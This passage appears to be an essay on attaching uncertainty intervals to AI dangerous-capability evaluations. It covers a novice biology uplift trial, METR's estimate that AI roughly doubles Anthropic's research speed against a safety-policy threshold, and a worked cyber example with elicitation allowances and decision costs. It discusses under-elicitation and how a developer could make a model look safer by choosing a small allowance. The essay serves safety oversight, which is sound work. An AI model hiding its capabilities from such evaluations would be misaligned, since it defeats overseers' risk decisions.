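The safety chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to requiring the missing part. Companies that sign it agree to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to account for possible under-elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been. Companies work out for themselves how large the margin should be.

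### A trial with 153 novices

Thresholds for biological weapons often concern how much a model helps people, which a test of the model alone can't measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) measured this help by randomly assigning 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without AI models. The tasks together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. About 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the group without AI completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

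These percentages represent 4 people in one group and 5 in the other, so the trial provides little information about the size of any effect on completion. A 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the two groups' Wilson intervals, runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher, and the upper end would mean that AI roughly doubled the completion rate.

The individual tasks provide more information because many more people completed them. The AI group did better on four of the five. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the posterior distribution for this multiplier is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 85% chance that AI helped at all and a 13% chance that it at least doubled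 the success rate.

A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no effect. To argue that a model is below a threshold, a developer has to show that the data are incompatible with a dangerous effect. Medical researchers make this kind of argument by choosing a margin before the trial and checking whether the whole interval lies on the safe side of it. An interval that reaches 2.62 doesn't rule out danger if a doubling of success on a typical task would be dangerous, but it is reassuring if only a fivefold increase would be.

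The trial was also too small to detect a doubling of the completion rate reliably. If AI had raised the rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a standard two-sided test would have found a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 320 people in each group. The interval applies to models from mid-2025, so anyone using it for a late-2026 model would also have to judge how much more the newer model helps.

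### A speed-up of about two

METR's study of Anthropic produced an interval that contains the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI.

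METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025. The table shows the results reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

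| Basis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include and the assumed distribution of task difficulty, which alone can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the choice of analysis adds at least as much uncertainty as the interval shows.

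Even taken at face value, the interval can't show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. If it is read as a probability distribution with a median of 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the speed-up exceeds 2. METR's measure also differs from the threshold's target, because the index covers well-specified tasks while the threshold concerns overall progress. The threshold compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained earlier rate, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have been in a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

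The threshold's other condition, that the speed-up is plausibly due to AI, depends even more on judgment. METR subjectively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have bought more computing power for experiments as its researchers became more productive, and that allowing for this lowers AI's share to under 50%. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that the cause was instead the introduction of reasoning models. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced them in 2024, and Anthropic's may have done the same a year later. Anthropic could still meet the condition if either explanation were partly right, because the policy requires only that the link to AI be plausible.

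In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and included the caveat that the true factor was plausibly higher. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Readers could have seen that possibility in August if Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.97 with an interval. The phrase "not yet" suggested that the estimate was precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

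Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show sensitive details to an independent party and publish that party's statement. METR's assessment is roughly such a statement, and it discloses that METR's team was not unanimous. But the judged range of 1.3 to 3 is harder to evaluate when readers can't see the evidence behind it.

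### Adding up the errors for 12 of 40

The 40-task example can show what happens when an evaluator puts the separate errors into one interval. Suppose the developer's threshold is a 50% success rate on cyber tasks of this kind, with the best setup anyone finds within a year of release. The model solved 12 of 40, so its observed rate is 30% and the sampling error is 7.2 points. The other numbers are illustrative:

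- Shifts from the choice of prompt, computers and software have a standard deviation of 5 points.
- Better elicitation is expected to add 8 points, and this allowance has a standard deviation of 6 points.

The allowance moves the center of the interval from 30% to 38%. If the three errors are independent, their variances add up:

√(7.2² + 5² + 6²) = 10.6 points.

The 95% interval is then 38 ± 1.96 × 10.6, or about 17% to 59%. The threshold is 12 points, or 1.13 standard deviations, above the center, and about 13% of the area under a bell curve lies beyond that point.

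| Errors included | Center | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Chance of exceeding 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 30% | 7.2 points | 16% to 44% | 0.3% |
| Sampling and setup | 30% | 8.8 points | 13% to 47% | 1% |
| Sampling, setup and elicitation | 38% | 10.6 points | 17% to 59% | 13% |

The last column relies on a Bayesian reading of each interval as a belief about the true rate. With a uniform prior and the exact calculation for small samples, the first figure would be 0.6% instead of 0.3%, still far below 13%.

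### When a missed crossing costs more than a false alarm

Whether 13% is high enough to act on depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. If the developer adds safeguards and the model was below the threshold, it has paid for a false alarm. If it does nothing and the model was above the threshold, it has missed a crossing. Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold. Acting has the lower expected cost when

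p × (cost of a missed crossing) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

If a missed crossing is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, adding safeguards has the lower expected loss when p, the probability of a crossing, is above 1/21, or about 5%. With the combined interval, p is 13%, so the expected loss is 0.13 × 20 = 2.6 false alarms without safeguards and 0.87 with them. With the sampling interval, p is 0.3%, and the expected loss is only 0.06 without safeguards and almost 1 with them. The developer would therefore add safeguards if it used the combined interval, but not if it used the sampling interval.

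The ratio of 20 is also illustrative, and choosing it is a value judgment that testing can't settle. But it doesn't have to be exact. At 13%, acting is the better choice as long as a missed crossing is at least 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. At 0.3%, it would have to be about 350 times as bad. The rule also assumes that the safeguards work. If they prevented only half of the harm, the developer should act above about 9%, which leads to the same decision in this example. By the same reasoning, a 40% chance that Anthropic's speed-up exceeded 2 would have been enough to act on if a missed crossing was at least 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

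### How much depends on the allowance

The elicitation allowance is the least certain number in the calculation. This table keeps the sampling and setup errors the same and changes only the allowance.

| Allowance for better elicitation | 95% interval | Chance of exceeding 50% | Act above 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% to 47% | 1% | No |
| +2, give or take 2 | 14% to 50% | 2% | No |
| +4, give or take 6 | 13% to 55% | 7% | Yes |
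| +8, give or take 3 | 20% to 56% | 10% | Yes |
| +8, give or take 6 | 17% to 59% | 13% | Yes |
| +8, give or take 12 | 9% to 67% | 21% | Yes |
| +12, give or take 6 | 21% to 63% | 23% | Yes |

If the allowance has a standard deviation of 6 points, acting is the better choice when its center is above about 2 points. Evaluators who expect gains of 5 and 12 points would therefore both act. An evaluator who is confident that almost nothing is left to gain would not, and the 40 test results can't show who is right.

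A bell curve may also be the wrong shape, because some past elicitation gaps were very large, such as GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71%. If there is a 90% chance that the original allowance is right and a 10% chance that someone finds a method that adds 30 points, give or take 6, the probability of exceeding the threshold rises from 13% to 20%.

The assumption of independent errors matters less here, because the chance of exceeding the threshold stays above 5% in each of the following cases. Setup and elicitation errors could easily have a common cause. For example, if the model misread the evaluator's prompt, its score would be unusually low and a better prompt would raise it more than usual. With a correlation of 0.5 between these two errors, the standard deviation rises to 12.0 points and the chance of exceeding the threshold to 16%. With a correlation of −0.5, the chance falls to 9%.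 In the extreme case where all three errors are perfectly correlated, their standard deviations add up to 18.2 points, the interval runs from 2% to 74%, and the chance is 25%.

The calculation can also help an evaluator decide what to measure next. In this example, trying harder to elicit the model is more useful for the decision than writing more tasks. With 400 tasks instead of 40 and the same 30% success rate, the chance of exceeding the threshold would fall only from 13% to 7%, so the developer should still act. If the evaluator instead spent the money on elicitation and became confident that further elicitation would add only about 2 points, the chance would fall to 2%. The work might also raise the score substantially, which would show the developer that the model is more dangerous than it looked.

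### What to put in the report

To repeat this calculation or replace one of its numbers, a reader needs five pieces of information.

- **Target quantity.** "The success rate on cyber tasks of this kind, with the best setup anyone finds within a year" is specific enough. "Cyber capability" is not.
- **Errors included and left out.** The report should give the size of each error and say whether someone measured or judged it. The interval of 17% to 59% leaves out cheating, faulty scoring and the difference between these tasks and attacks on defended networks.
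- **Method.** This includes the formula, the number and sources of the tasks, the attempts at each, and the setups. Task-by-task results would let others recompute the interval.
- **Past coverage.** The developer should say how many of its earlier intervals contained the later result. At first, most would have to write that they have no record.
- **A dated forecast.** For example, the developer could give a 13% chance that someone will get this model above 50% on these tasks by the end of 2027, and name who will run the test.

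The last two items depend on each other, because today's forecasts become the track record for later reports. The estimates of Anthropic's speed-up listed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show how much information is lost without these items. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, a later estimate was about 1.7, and METR's was 1.9. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. If each estimate had come with an interval and a date for checking it, readers would know whether the forecasters had been overconfident or the speed-up had really grown. Even then, the estimates would count as much less than four independent tests, because they share much of their data.

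### Cost, false precision and convenient width

Calculating the intervals takes minutes, and ten attempts at each of 40 cyber tasks would cost about $4,000 at AISI's average of $10 per attempt. Skilled elicitation is more expensive, and a laboratory trial with 640 novices would be very expensive. Developers could object that all this takes too much time, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that companies produce their reports on aggressive commercial schedules. Evaluators could therefore save the expensive work for models near a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar approach, in which developers run part of a benchmark first and then run the rest if the first results are concerning.

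A very low score is a good reason to stop testing only if the evaluator has already used a competent scaffold. A model that solved 2 of 40 tasks (5%) would have less than a 1% chance of exceeding 50% under every allowance in the table, but GPT-4 Turbo also started at 5%.

False precision is a more serious objection. "13%" looks like a measurement, but two of the three errors behind it were estimated by judgment, and readers may forget this when they repeat the number. Mowshowitz, for instance, labels METR's range of 1.3 to 3 a "CI" (confidence interval), when METR had only said that values in that range wouldn't surprise it. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing the range of answers, here 1% to 23%, and showing the sampling interval separately. Someone who calls the risk "low" instead of giving a number still makes an assumption about elicitation, but readers can't see what it is.

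A wide interval can also be used to justify opposite decisions. A developer could cite the lower part of a 17–59% interval to release the model, while a critic could cite the upper part to demand a delay. The developer can prevent this by committing, before the test, to act if the probability of exceeding the threshold is above a stated level. When the central estimate is below the threshold, greater uncertainty then makes a release harder to justify, so the developer can't make its model look safer by testing less. If the total error in the example doubled to 21 points, the probability of exceeding the threshold would rise from 13% to 29%.

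The developer could still make the model look safer by choosing a small allowance. Changing it from "+8, give or take 6" to "+2, give or take 2" is enough to avoid adding safeguards, and the mistake would become clear only when the forecast is scored a year later. The allowance should therefore come from people who don't gain from the release, such as outside evaluators or forecasters with a record on similar questions. If the developer disagrees with them, it can publish its own allowance beside theirs, and both can be scored.
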